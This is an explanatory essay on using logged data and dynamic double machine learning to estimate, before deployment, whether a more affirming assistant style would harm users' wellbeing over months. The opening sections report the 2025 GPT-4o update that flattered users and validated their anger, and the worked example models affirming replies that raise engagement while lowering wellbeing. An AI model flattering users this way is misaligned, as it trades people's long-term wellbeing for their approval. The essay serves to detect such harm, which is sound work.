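# Estimating Sustained Harm to Users from Logged Data Before a New Assistant or Recommender Policy Is Deployed

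## The question and the terms it needs

Off-policy evaluation means estimating what would happen under one decision rule from data collected under another. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, list medicine, digital advertising and recommendation among the fields where it is especially important, since a live trial there can be costly or unethical and can harm people. Companies that run recommender systems and AI assistants already log what the system did, how users responded and sometimes how users said they felt. Mostly they want to know which version people will click on or come back to. The same logs might also let a company estimate, before releasing a new version, whether it would harm users over weeks or months of use.

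Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant and has a year of logs from the present version. Its designers want the next version to be more affirming. For example, when a user describes a quarrel with her sister, the assistant should take her side more often and bring up the sister's point of view less often. Early testers like the new style, and users who get an affirming reply tend to return the next day. One designer worries about the user who brings every quarrel to the assistant for six months, leaves each conversation feeling better, and ends up finding her sister and friends tiring by comparison. A week-long test would miss that. But the company has been sending a monthly wellbeing questionnaire to users who agreed to answer it, and some of the present version's replies were much more affirming than others. Can the company use these records to estimate what six months of the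 new style would do to users, without exposing anyone to it?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a randomised test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, then started a full rollback three days after completing the release. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the mistake to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The episode shows that an affirming style can pass the usual checks. It cannot show whether that style does lasting harm, because hardly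 anyone used the update for longer than a few days.

The *logging policy* is the rule the deployed system used to choose its actions while the company was recording the data. In the story it is the present version, including its instructions, its settings and any randomness in its replies. The *candidate policy* is the new rule the company wants to evaluate for its effect on users before deployment (Douglas and many others call it the "target policy"). An *action* is what the system does at one step, such as a recommendation, a reply or a style of reply; statisticians call it a "treatment". The *user state* is everything on record about a user up to a given step that may affect later actions or outcomes, such as her earlier messages, the style of the replies she got and her last questionnaire score. *Sustained harm* is a loss of wellbeing that comes from repeated exposure over weeks or months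 and may be absent after one exposure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild instance from a three-week experiment. Users of an affirming assistant became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of a neutral one, although the conversations with the assistant made them feel good.

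Douglas and colleagues describe a recommender for a streaming service whose home page has one prominent slot. The action is the playlist, podcast or audiobook that the service puts there, the user state is who is looking and when, and the outcome is whether the person plays it. They treat each visit as separate, with the outcome known immediately. This doesn't work for sustained harm, because earlier recommendations can change the user who sees later ones. If late-night recommendations make someone lose sleep over a whole winter, for example, the analysis has to follow that user through time.

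The same limit applies to one of the few evaluations of this kind on a conversational system. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) evaluates each turn separately and makes no claim about long-run value. It uses logs from a health coach built on a large language model to estimate what would have happened if the coach had chosen its tools and reply style (concise or detailed) by other rules. Always using a tool came out best on average, but for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities it was clearly worse than never using one, on both task outcomes and satisfaction. The pilot had seven users and 280 rated turns, spread over four such groups, so the results illustrate a method more than they establish a fact about health coaching.

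An assistant's next version will write sentences that appear in no old log, so the action has to be defined more broadly than the exact text of a reply. Off-policy evaluation can still work if the company defines the action as a feature that both versions' replies share, such as how strongly a reply affirms the user, and treats the candidate as a different way of setting that feature. The estimate then covers only the effect of changing that feature, not other differences between the two versions.

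Companies also screen new assistants without using logs of the candidate's actions. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's approach. Each candidate answers 4,832 fixed conversation excerpts, and a classifier scores the answers by how likely a user would be to start a new session within six hours. A further step converts the scores into a predicted change in seven-day engagement. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the method never predicted a significant effect in the wrong direction. That is a good record for its purpose, but the method predicts only engagement over a week, and in the main test the candidate answers only once per excerpt. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for violations of a design code for social AI, has a similar limitation. The earlier replies in its conversations come from ChatGPT, so the benchmark measures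 how a model answers at a given point but not how the model's own earlier replies would have changed the conversation.

### Before what?

To detect a harm "before measuring it directly" can mean three things, and they make very different demands on the data.

The company may mean *before it deploys the candidate policy*. Its logs then include wellbeing, but only for people who used the current version. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020) addresses this problem with an estimator called dynamic DML. The estimator takes complete user histories, each with the states and actions at every step and an outcome at the end, and estimates the average outcome under a policy that nobody has yet run. The company can hope to learn about month six of the new style because it has questionnaire scores from month six of the old one.

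It may instead mean *before the long run has elapsed*. Suppose the assistant launched in October and the company wants to know in December how users will be doing the following summer. No user has a history of that length under any version. The company has to predict the later months from the first weeks, usually with a *surrogate*, which is a short-term measure used to predict a long-term outcome. This requires the further assumptions that the whole long-run effect passes through the short-term measure, and that the link between the measure and the outcome is the same for the new version as in the data used to estimate it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with people from 15 online platforms. Its standard case is using seven days of engagement data to predict daily active users six months after a change in ranking. It adds that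 a change to a chatbot's model or instructions may pose a similar problem. Many of the participants doubted the assumptions for their own platforms when the link was estimated from observational data.

Or the company may mean *before anyone has measured wellbeing at all*. No estimator can help with that, because every method in this family relates recorded actions to a recorded outcome. A company can easily end up in this position. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which concerns a deployed assistant, explains that change on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, cannot be measured at the scale of the service because surveys are a burden and people drop out, whereas return visits are logged automatically. A company whose only recorded outcome is return visits could apply dynamic DML correctly and get a precise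 estimate of how affirming replies affect return visits. In the story, that estimate would probably be favourable, partly because of the user who has tired of her sister.

### Two conditions on the logs

The logs must record users' wellbeing and also allow a fair comparison between users who got more affirming replies and users who got fewer.

*Sequential exogeneity* is the assumption that, given the recorded history, each action is unrelated to how the user would fare under any sequence of actions. Among users whose records are the same up to today, who gets an affirming reply today must be as good as random, and the same must hold at every later step. Course notes from the University of Washington call this condition "sequential randomization". Suppose people tend to turn on an assistant's supportive-tone setting while going through a divorce, and the log records the setting but not the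 divorce. Affirming replies will then coincide with falling wellbeing, and the estimated effect of the replies will include the effect of the divorce. A company can rule this out by choosing actions at random with probabilities that depend only on what it records. Douglas and colleagues assume this design, so in their setting the condition holds by construction at each visit. An analyst using logs from ordinary service has to argue that it holds.

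*Overlap* is the condition that the logging policy sometimes took the actions the candidate policy would take, in similar user states. If the present version never endorses a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medication, and the affirming version sometimes would, the logs contain no case from which to estimate the consequences, however many users they cover. Overlap can also be partial, and its degree strongly affects how much data an accurate estimate needs. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a candidate policy that recommends only the ten best. They found that 1,000 observations from a logging policy that concentrated on the items it estimated to be best gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 observations from recommending items uniformly at random.

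### How much data an answer takes

The error in estimating a simple quantity, such as an average, usually shrinks at the *parametric rate*, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of independent units. If 10,000 users are enough to estimate the change in a wellbeing score to within 0.2 points, halving that error to 0.1 takes 40,000. The unit here is the user, so a thousand messages from one person count as one unit.

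A regression with a fixed formula can reach this rate because it estimates only a handful of numbers from the data. But if the formula is wrong, the model will be "converging very quickly to the wrong answer", as Naimi and Kennedy put it in *Nonparametric Double Robustness* (2017). Flexible machine learning methods such as random forests don't assume a fixed formula, but their error shrinks more slowly. They have to estimate the shape of the relation as well as its size, and when the user state has many features, any one region of the data contains few users who resemble each other. Kennedy's review *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) gives an example with 50 features and a fairly smooth relation, where the error of even the best possible method shrinks only with the twelfth root of the sample size. Halving that error takes about 4,096 times as many users,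 so the company with 10,000 users would need about 41 million.

Regularisation slows convergence further. Methods that handle many features pull the fitted relation towards a simpler one so that it varies less from sample to sample. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* that this leaves a bias, which typically shrinks more slowly than the parametric rate.

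A year of conversations has far more than 50 features, so the company can hardly describe the user state without flexible methods. But it wants to estimate only one number, the change in wellbeing, with an error that shrinks at the parametric rate.

### Four views

Lewis and Syrgkanis would estimate that number from the logs by using machine learning for the background predictions and assuming a simple mathematical form for the effect of the actions. Others would assume no such form and would instead give more weight to the recorded histories that the candidate policy would have made more likely. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures from a short experiment into one prediction of the new version's long-run effect. After discussing such projections, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term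 experiment", which for the company would mean giving the affirming version to a random group of users and waiting the full six months.

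## The case for estimating from logs: dynamic double machine learning

No user in the company's logs received the more affirming style for months. For each week, Lewis and Syrgkanis's method estimates how much a more affirming style in that week alone changes wellbeing at the end of the period, and then adds up the weekly effects. The logs can be used to estimate these effects because the present version's replies varied from week to week. The sum can then describe the effect of a sequence of replies that no user received.

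### The model

Lewis and Syrgkanis explain the method with a model of three equations, where T(t) is the action in week t, X(t) is the user state and Y(t) is the outcome.

- State: X(t) = A T(t−1) + B X(t−1) + noise
- Action: T(t) = p(T(t−1), X(t), noise)
- Outcome: Y(t) = θ T(t) + μ X(t) + noise

A is the effect of last week's action on the state, and B is the share of last week's state that carries over. θ is the immediate effect of an action on the outcome, and μ is the effect of the state on the outcome. The function p is the logging policy, which can take any form. The noise terms stand for everything else that happens in a week, and in the basic model they are independent of all states and actions up to that point. This is a Markov model, meaning that what comes next depends on the past only through the latest state and action. Later results in the paper require only sequential exogeneity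 and allow the effect of an action to depend on the user's history through "blip functions".

The *dynamic treatment effect* of week t is the change in the final outcome from raising that week's action by one unit while all later actions stay at a fixed baseline. For the last week, this is θ. An action one week earlier affects the final outcome only through the state. It changes the state by A, and the state changes the outcome by μ, so its effect is μA. For an action one more week back, only the part of the state change that carries over, given by B, reaches the final week, so the effect is μBA. Each earlier week adds another factor of B, giving μBBA and so on. The effect of a whole sequence of actions, compared with staying at the baseline, is the sum of each week's action multiplied by its effect.

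### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. The state is a single score for how much a user relies on the assistant for emotional support. T(t) measures how affirming the replies are in week t, where 0 is the current version's average and 1 is the new style.

- Reliance: X(t) = 0.5 T(t−1) + 0.8 X(t−1) + noise
- Wellbeing = 0.10 T(t) − 0.30 X(t) + noise
- Engagement = 0.20 T(t) + 0.30 X(t) + noise

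An affirming week makes the user feel slightly better straight away. It also raises her reliance the following week by half a point, and four fifths of that increase remains a week later. Each point of reliance lowers her wellbeing by 0.30, perhaps because she sees less of her sister and her friends.

The effects on final wellbeing, starting with the latest week's action, are +0.10, −0.15, −0.12 and −0.096. They keep shrinking by a fifth for each week further back. For engagement the effects are +0.20, +0.15, +0.12 and +0.096. Adding them up gives the effect of using the new style every week:

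| Weeks of the new style | Reliance in the last week | Effect on wellbeing | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| 4 | 1.22 | −0.266 | +0.566 |
| 8 | 1.98 | about −0.49 | about +0.79 |

A one-week test would favour the new style on both measures. By the eighth week, users' wellbeing would be about half a point lower, but engagement would be higher than ever because the reliance that lowers wellbeing also brings people back.

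### Why one regression on all the actions fails

A two-week version of the example shows why we can't estimate these effects from logs by regressing final wellbeing on every week's action at once. Suppose everyone starts with no reliance and the replies in week 1 vary at random. In week 2, the present version is more affirming towards more reliant users because they ask for reassurance more often. Let the action in week 2 equal the user's reliance plus noise, and let every random term have a variance of 1.

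The true effects are −0.15 for week 1 and +0.10 for week 2, so two weeks of the new style would cause a net loss of 0.05 points. The regression on both actions gives −0.075 and −0.05, a total loss of 0.125. More data would not help, because the regression converges to these values as the number of users grows. Some people became more reliant in week 2 for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as a few lonely days. They felt worse and also received more affirming replies, so the regression attributes some of their low mood to the replies.

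The error can also hide the harm. Suppose the present version has a safeguard that makes its replies to reliant users less affirming by the same amount. The same regression would then give a total of +0.175, and the new style would look clearly good for people.

Adding reliance in week 2 to the regression as a control gives the correct effect for week 2, +0.10, but an effect of zero for week 1. The affirming replies in week 1 did their damage by raising reliance, so comparing users with equal reliance leaves that damage out. The estimated total is therefore +0.10, which shows no harm.

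Epidemiologists call this situation *treatment-confounder feedback*. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (2019) gives the example of epoetin, a drug for people with end-stage kidney disease. Doctors base each dose on the patient's haemoglobin level, which also predicts survival, and earlier doses have already changed that level. Regression, matching and stratification give biased estimates if the analyst leaves haemoglobin out, and may do so even if the analyst includes it.

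Adjusting for reliance can hide part of the effect, and it can also introduce bias from hidden traits. *Causal Inference with Orthogonalized Regression Adjustment* (Bates, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) calls these traits "phantoms". Suppose affirming replies make people rely more on the assistant, while sociable people rely on it less and feel better whatever replies they get. The logs don't record sociability. Among users with equal reliance, those who received more affirming replies are probably more sociable, because something must have offset the replies' effect on their reliance. They feel better because they are sociable, but the analysis attributes this to the affirming replies. Sociability doesn't influence which replies people get, so it biases the estimate only if the analyst adjusts for reliance.

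James Robins, a biostatistician, began working on this problem in 1982. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), one of the questions behind his work was whether a given long-term exposure is harmful, which is also the company's question. He developed several families of solutions, called g-methods. Dynamic DML is a version of one of them, g-estimation, that can use machine learning.

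### Working backwards from the last week

Lewis and Syrgkanis adjust each week's action only for the state in which the system chose it, and never for anything that happened afterwards. They start from the end:

1. Predict final wellbeing from the user state in the last week, and predict the last week's action from the same state. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. The remainders are the *residuals*.
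2. Regress the wellbeing residuals on the action residuals. The slope is the estimated effect of the last action.
3. Subtract that effect from each user's final wellbeing, in proportion to the last action she received. What is left is an estimate of how she would have fared with the baseline action in the last week.
4. Go back one week and repeat, with the adjusted wellbeing as the outcome and the earlier week's state as the control.

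In the two-week example, reliance predicts all of week 2's action except its noise, so the action residual is that noise. Among equally reliant users, those who happened to get more affirming replies felt better by 0.10 for each unit of difference. Subtracting this effect from everyone's final wellbeing leaves −0.30 times week 2 reliance, plus noise. That reliance is half of week 1's action, plus noise. Because week 1's action was random, regressing the adjusted wellbeing on it gives −0.15. The two effects add up to −0.05, which is the true answer.

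The predictions in the first step are *nuisance functions*, which the estimator needs but which are not of interest themselves. The published algorithm can use machine learning to make all of them before it estimates any effects. For every week, it predicts final wellbeing, that week's action and each later action from that week's state, then does the subtraction using the residuals. Earlier versions of g-estimation with similar protection against prediction errors required a prediction that depended on the unknown effects, so the analyst had to guess the effects first. The published algorithm needs many predictions, with 44 for eight weekly steps with one action and 377 for 26 steps.

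Lewis and Syrgkanis prove in their Theorem 2 that the backward steps identify every weekly effect, provided that the user state never fully predicts the action. They write λ (lambda) for the *residual variation*, the variance in the logged action that the state does not predict. In the two-week example, λ is 1 in week 2. If the user's reliance fully determined the present version's replies, λ and every action residual would be zero, leaving no variation in the action to compare.

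### Why rough predictions are good enough

The user state in real logs is a long record of conversations, and predictions from it will be imperfect. Dynamic DML can still estimate the effect accurately because small errors in the predictions largely cancel out.

In the two-week example, the correct predictions for week 2 are 1 times reliance for the action and −0.20 times reliance for wellbeing. Suppose regularisation shrinks both by 10%. Regressing residuals on residuals then estimates the last week's effect as 0.096, when the true value is 0.10. A simpler approach estimates only the part of wellbeing that comes from reliance, subtracts it and regresses the rest on the raw action. If that estimate is also 10% too small, the result is 0.083. If all the predictions are instead only 5% too small, the simpler approach gives 0.092, which halves its error, while the residual method gives 0.099,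 which cuts its error to a quarter.

The residual method does better because it subtracts what the state predicts from both wellbeing and the action. An error in predicting wellbeing then biases the result only to the extent that it is correlated with an error in predicting the action. If both errors are about a tenth in size, the bias is about a hundredth.

*Neyman orthogonality* is the general name for this property, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Write m for the quantity whose average should be zero at the true effect. In the residual method, m is the wellbeing residual minus the effect times the action residual, all multiplied by the action residual. Let θ₀ be the true effect, h₀ the true nuisance functions, h any wrong version of them, and W the data on one user. The condition is

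d/dr E[ m(W; θ₀, h₀ + r(h − h₀)) ] = 0 at r = 0.

Here r measures how far the predictions have moved from the truth towards the wrong version, and E is the average over users. The condition requires the average of m to have zero slope at the truth, so small prediction errors in any direction hardly change it. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the residual method satisfies the condition and the simpler approach does not.

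Orthogonality deals with predictions that are slightly wrong on average, but flexible models can also fit noise in their training data. In the extreme case, a model that had memorised the action for every user would leave residuals of zero, even though the system had chosen those actions partly at random. Lewis and Syrgkanis prevent this with *cross-fitting*. They split the users at random into two halves, fit the predictions on one half and compute residuals for the other, then swap. They estimate the effects from the pooled residuals, so every user contributes to the estimates, but no user's residual comes from a model trained on her data.

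The usual benchmark is that each nuisance error should shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of users. With 10,000 users, n^(−1/4) is 0.1. Two errors of this size multiply to 0.01, which equals 1/√10,000, the scale of ordinary sampling error. If the errors shrink faster than the benchmark, the bias they cause becomes negligible beside the sampling error as n grows, and the effect estimate reaches the parametric rate, n^(−1/2). Halving a nuisance error that shrinks at exactly the benchmark rate takes 16 times as many users, compared with four times as many for the error in the effect estimate.

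The paper's condition is a little more flexible. It requires the error in predicting each week's action, multiplied by the sum of the errors in predicting wellbeing and the present and later actions, to shrink faster than one over the square root of n. A company with a poor model of wellbeing can therefore compensate with a very good model of its own system's choices. If the company had chosen actions at random with known probabilities, it would not need to estimate those choices, so the first factor would be zero and the bias from the wellbeing predictions would disappear. This is a strong practical reason to build some randomisation into a deployed assistant and to record the probabilities.

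Without such randomisation, the benchmark is hard to reach. In Kennedy's example with 50 features, even the best possible method falls far short of it. Ahrens and colleagues say that no known method reaches the benchmark when the relation has many inputs and no simplifying structure. They add that many of the theoretical guarantees for machine learning do not apply to standard software run with its default settings.

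They also reanalyse data that resemble an assistant's logs in that much of the relevant information is text. The data come from MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and are used to estimate how a job's pay affects the time it takes to find a worker, after accounting for the job's description. The estimates varied enough between reasonable machine learning methods to change the economic conclusion. A company that estimates the effect of affirming replies should therefore try several methods and be suspicious if the harm appears under only one of them.

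### The confidence interval

Once the predictions are good enough, Theorem 4 of Lewis and Syrgkanis gives the weekly effects a joint normal distribution in large samples. An analyst can then put a confidence interval around any weighted sum of them. For eight weeks of the new style, every weight is 1, and the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(v/n),

where v is a variance that the analyst computes from the residuals. The weekly estimates depend on each other, since any mistake about the last week goes into the adjusted outcome for the week before. The formula for v includes this dependence. A separate result, Theorem 3, limits the error for a given number of users, and that limit gets looser as λ falls and as the number of weeks grows.

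Suppose the company found an effect of −0.49 after eight weeks, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.29. The whole interval lies below zero, so if the assumptions hold, the company has good evidence of harm from a style it has never deployed. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of users. If the log leaves out the divorces that lead people to turn on the supportive-tone setting, adding users would only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate. The documentation for a software version of the method, EconML's *Dynamic Double Machine Learning*, also requires all such confounders to be in the data.

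### States with more variables than users

A year of conversations can yield more variables per user than the company has users. Ordinary regression cannot handle this because it would have to estimate more coefficients than there are users. Lewis and Syrgkanis show that their method still works if only a few of the variables matter and the logging policy is also linear.

The predictions come from the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Suppose each prediction depends on at most s of the p variables in the state, and the log covers n users. The prediction error is then roughly proportional to s times the square root of log(p)/n. Adding irrelevant variables raises the error slowly, by only about 40% when the number of recorded variables goes from a thousand to a million. The number of relevant variables is more tightly constrained, because s has to grow more slowly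 than the fourth root of n, which is 10 for 10,000 users and about 32 for a million. This condition on growth rates does not set an exact limit, but it suggests how short the list of relevant variables should be.

Whether this is plausible depends both on how many variables affect wellbeing directly and on what affects those variables. In the case that Lewis and Syrgkanis give as sufficient, the few variables that matter must also evolve separately from all the others. Suppose only reliance and sleep directly affect a user's wellbeing, but her workload affects her sleep and the school calendar affects her workload. Then workload and the calendar help predict how she will feel in two months, so they belong on the list too. The company therefore can't be sure that the list will be short.

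Even so, this is a much easier problem than modelling the user completely. Dynamic DML needs only the combinations μA, μBA and so on, which is one number per week for each kind of action. It never estimates A, B and μ separately. A complete model would require estimating all three for every variable and then simulating the new style. According to the dynamic DML paper, nobody can estimate all the coefficients at the parametric rate if the number of non-zero ones grows with n at any polynomial rate.

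### Tests on simulated data

Lewis and Syrgkanis test the method on simulated data, so that they know the true effects. In one comparison, with 400 users and 100 state variables, they estimate the effects of the latest action and the two before it. The intervals from dynamic DML contain the true effect for all three. The alternatives include ordinary regression and one-step double machine learning, with no controls, with controls from the time of the action or with controls from the time of the outcome. Some come close for the latest action, but they miss the effects of earlier ones. Those earlier effects matter most for sustained harm, since in the invented example only the latest action looks beneficial.

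That comparison uses a single simulated dataset. The main test uses 1,000 datasets for each sample size, with two kinds of action and 450 state variables. The method's 95% intervals should contain the true effect 95% of the time. They did so 91% to 94.5% of the time with 500 users, depending on the effect, and 94% to 95% of the time with 2,000. With 500 users, cross-fitting leaves only 250 to fit each prediction, which is fewer than the number of variables.

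These are good results, but the simulated data came from the model that the method assumes. The effects were linear, the state contained every confounder, and the system's choices included fresh random noise at every step. Only two of the 450 variables affected the actions or the outcome, and those two evolved separately from the rest, as the Lasso theory requires. The simulations show that the algorithm performs as the theorems predict when their conditions hold, but they provide no evidence that data from an assistant's users would meet those conditions.

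An independent test has the same limitation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, programmed a two-step version of dynamic DML and applied it to simulated families in a home-visiting scheme, loosely based on a real prevention programme for children with behavioural problems. Each family had 20 baseline measures, and a counsellor could visit in each of two semesters. How the family was doing after the first visit affected both the chance of a second visit and the final outcome. With 4,000 families and 200 simulated datasets, the 95% intervals from dynamic DML contained the true effect of the first visit 97% of the time and of the second visit 93% of the time. A regression that ignored how families were doing between the visits produced intervals that contained the true effect 1% of the time for the first visit and never for the second. It estimated the second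 visit's effect at about 1.43 on average, when the true effect was 0.5.

Rawat's test adds some reassurance because someone other than the inventors got the method to work, and did so with yes-or-no actions that followed a nonlinear rule, where the original simulations used a linear one. But the simulated effects of the visits were again linear, and the data included every confounder.

Rawat also notes that the original paper contains no application to real data. The nearest one in the survey is a study of 474 dialysis patients by Jaman and colleagues, who used a related form of g-estimation on each patient's first six sessions to compare two treatment centres. The outcome was a volume of fluid, so the setting is very different from measuring wellbeing over six months of conversations.

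### What the assumed shape buys

The linear form lets the company predict the effect of a sequence that nobody received by adding up weekly effects, but it could also make the method fail without warning. Suppose reliance does no harm until it reaches a level that takes a month of affirming replies, and the present version rarely stays affirming for more than a week. Almost no user in the logs would have reached the harmful level. The estimated effect of each affirming week would be close to zero or slightly positive, and the sum over eight weeks would be favourable. The interval could also be narrow. More elaborate forms can allow for some of this, for example by letting the effect of an affirming week depend on how many came before it. But somebody has to think of the right form, and the logs have to contain enough users with several affirming weeks in a row.

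*Automatic debiased machine learning for dynamic treatment effects and general nested functionals* (Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues, 2022) estimates the outcome of a sequence of actions with flexible regressions at every step, so an analyst can avoid choosing a functional form. It corrects each regression with weights that make the recorded histories resemble those under the sequence of interest. Its confidence interval also narrows at the parametric rate, again provided that products of errors are small at each step. *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* (2025) applies a similar approach to sequences of labour-market programmes. Its correction for a two-step sequence divides by the probability of the first programme times the probability of the second.

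So overlap is a better reason to assume a linear effect than the parametric rate, which does not justify the assumption on its own. If the present version chose between an affirming and a neutral style each week by coin toss, about 39 of 10,000 users would receive eight affirming weeks in a row. A method that assumes no shape for the effect must rely heavily on those 39 and on users with nearly the same sequence. Only about one user in 67 million would receive 26 affirming weeks in a row. Dynamic DML can use all 10,000 users to estimate the effect of each week, because each of them received one of the two styles that week. A company that wants to know the effect of six months of a new style, and has logs from only one version, almost has to make some assumption about shape.

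## Evaluating a policy that responds to the user

The calculations so far gave every user the same sequence of replies, such as eight affirming weeks in a row. In deployment, the more affirming version would respond to what each user tells it, and its designers might add a safeguard that makes it less affirming towards users who have come to rely on it. Its replies in the third month would then depend on how reliant a user has become, which depends on its replies in the first two months. The logs show only how reliant people became under the current version, so the company can't look up which replies the more affirming version would have given.

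### Blips and Robins's identity

Robins's solution is to change one week's action at a time. Among users who had a certain history up to week t and then received action a, the *blip function* gives the average difference in final wellbeing between receiving a that week and receiving a baseline action, if the candidate policy chose every later reply in both cases. A *structural nested mean model* is a set of assumptions about these blips, but not about the rest of a user's life, such as how her mood changes from week to week.

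The two-week example shows how a blip depends on the replies that follow. A unit of affirmation in week 1 raises reliance by 0.5, and final wellbeing is 0.10 times week 2's affirmation minus 0.30 times reliance. Suppose the candidate's action is 1 in week 1 and 1 minus the user's reliance in week 2. The week 2 blip is still 0.10 per unit. The effect of week 1 was −0.15 per unit when later replies stayed fixed, but the blip is now −0.20 because the added reliance also reduces week 2's affirmation by half a unit. If the candidate instead became more affirming as reliance rose, by one unit per point, the week 1 blip would be −0.10.

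Robins proved the following identity, which holds under sequential exogeneity. Y is final wellbeing and γ(t) is the blip function for week t:

average wellbeing under the candidate = average of [ Y − Σ γ(t) of the logged action + Σ γ(t) of the candidate's action ]

The analyst starts with each user's observed wellbeing, subtracts the blips of the actions the user received, and adds the blips of the actions the candidate policy would have taken given the same history.

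Suppose a user gets an action of 0 in week 1, has a few lonely days, reaches a reliance of 1, and gets an action of 1 in week 2. Leaving out noise, her final wellbeing is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. At a reliance of 1, the candidate's action would be 0, so the week 2 correction is −0.10. In week 1, the candidate's action would be 1 instead of 0, so the correction is −0.20. Adding both corrections to her final wellbeing gives −0.50. Working through both weeks under the candidate gives the same result. Her reliance would reach 1.5, the candidate's week 2 action would be −0.5, and her final wellbeing would be −0.05 − 0.45 = −0.50.

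The correction for week 2 used a reliance of 1, although she would have reached 1.5 under the candidate. This causes no error, because the blip for week 1 already includes the effect of the extra half point and of how the candidate responds to it. The company therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the state each user would have been in under the candidate. In this simple model the correction is exact for every user, but in general it is correct only on average.

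The company needs to know what the candidate policy would do in each logged history. It could run the candidate on the logged conversations and score how affirming its replies are. When each step covers a week, this is only approximate, because the user wrote her later messages that week in response to the current policy.

### From blips to a policy value

To estimate the blips, Lewis and Syrgkanis assume each one is a weighted sum of a few features the analyst chooses in advance. All the features equal zero for the baseline action, and the weights, written ψ, are unknown. One feature could be the level of affirmation, another that level multiplied by the user's current reliance, and another that level multiplied by the number of affirming weeks in the past month. The features can be arbitrarily nonlinear, since the blip only has to be linear in the weights.

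Their Algorithm 3 then generalises the backward procedure for fixed sequences:

1. For each user and week, compute the features of the logged action and of the action the candidate would take in the same history. Call the difference, logged minus candidate, Q.
2. Estimate the coefficients by working backwards as before, with Q in place of the action and the user's whole history in place of her latest state.
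3. For each user, subtract ψ times Q, summed over all weeks, from her final wellbeing. The average over users is the estimated wellbeing under the candidate.

The last step comes from Corollary 9 of the paper, but the published formula has a plus sign where step 3 has a minus. The minus is correct under Robins's identity because Q is logged minus candidate. Code that copies the published formula can report harm as benefit. In the two-week example, it would give average wellbeing under the candidate as +0.10 instead of −0.10.

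The corollary also gives a 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × √((a + b)/n)

Here a is the variance in adjusted wellbeing between users, and b comes from the uncertainty in the coefficients. The term b tends to grow as the candidate's typical actions move away from the logged ones. If the features are right and the machine learning predictions are accurate enough, the interval narrows at the parametric rate.

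Lewis and Syrgkanis tested these policy values in simulations with ten randomly chosen rules. The rules depended only on features that the actions cannot change, so the simulations did not cover a policy that responds to reliance it has caused.

### When the effect differs between users

The parametric rate in Corollary 9 requires that a short list of features describe the blips correctly. A hypothetical example shows what can happen when the list leaves out needed features.

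Suppose the action is whether the assistant endorses a user's side of a quarrel. It lowers the wellbeing of 5% of users by 1.0 and raises everyone else's by 0.05, so the true average effect is −0.0025. The present version has a safeguard. It endorses the vulnerable users' side only about 2% of the time, while for everyone else it is a coin toss. The residual variation of a yes-or-no action with probability p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 for the vulnerable users and 0.25 for the others. The analyst uses the action as the only feature, and so assumes that it affects everyone equally. The estimate converges to

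(0.05 × 0.02 × (−1.0) + 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ +0.046.

The regression weights each group by its size times its residual variation, so vulnerable users, who are 5% of the people, get only 0.4% of the weight. With 100,000 users and a residual standard deviation of one point in wellbeing, the 95% interval runs from about 0.033 to 0.058, and the company would conclude that endorsing people's side of a quarrel is good for them. The safeguard makes this mistake more likely, because the better it protects vulnerable users now, the less weight they get in the estimate of what would happen without it.

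Lal and Chou (2025), in *Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, show that for a yes-or-no action the bias in general equals the covariance between people's individual effects and the weights they get from residual variation, which is about 0.048 here. This bias remains even with no confounding and perfect predictions. A similar bias can arise when everyone responds in the same way but the effect levels off at larger doses. In one of their simulations of this case, the true average effect was 0.365, but a million observations gave an interval from 0.247 to 0.249. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (2020) also calls a constant effect a strong assumption that analysts should use with caution.

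In the invented example, the remedy is to add a feature equal to the action multiplied by an indicator for vulnerable users. The company should already have that indicator, because the safeguard can respond only to something the system can detect. About 100 of the 5,000 vulnerable users in the logs received the endorsement anyway, which is enough to estimate the effect on their group with an interval from about −1.2 to −0.8. The interval for the average effect over all users would run from about −0.02 to +0.01. The company would therefore learn almost nothing from the average, and would see the clear harm to vulnerable users only if it estimated the effect on them separately.

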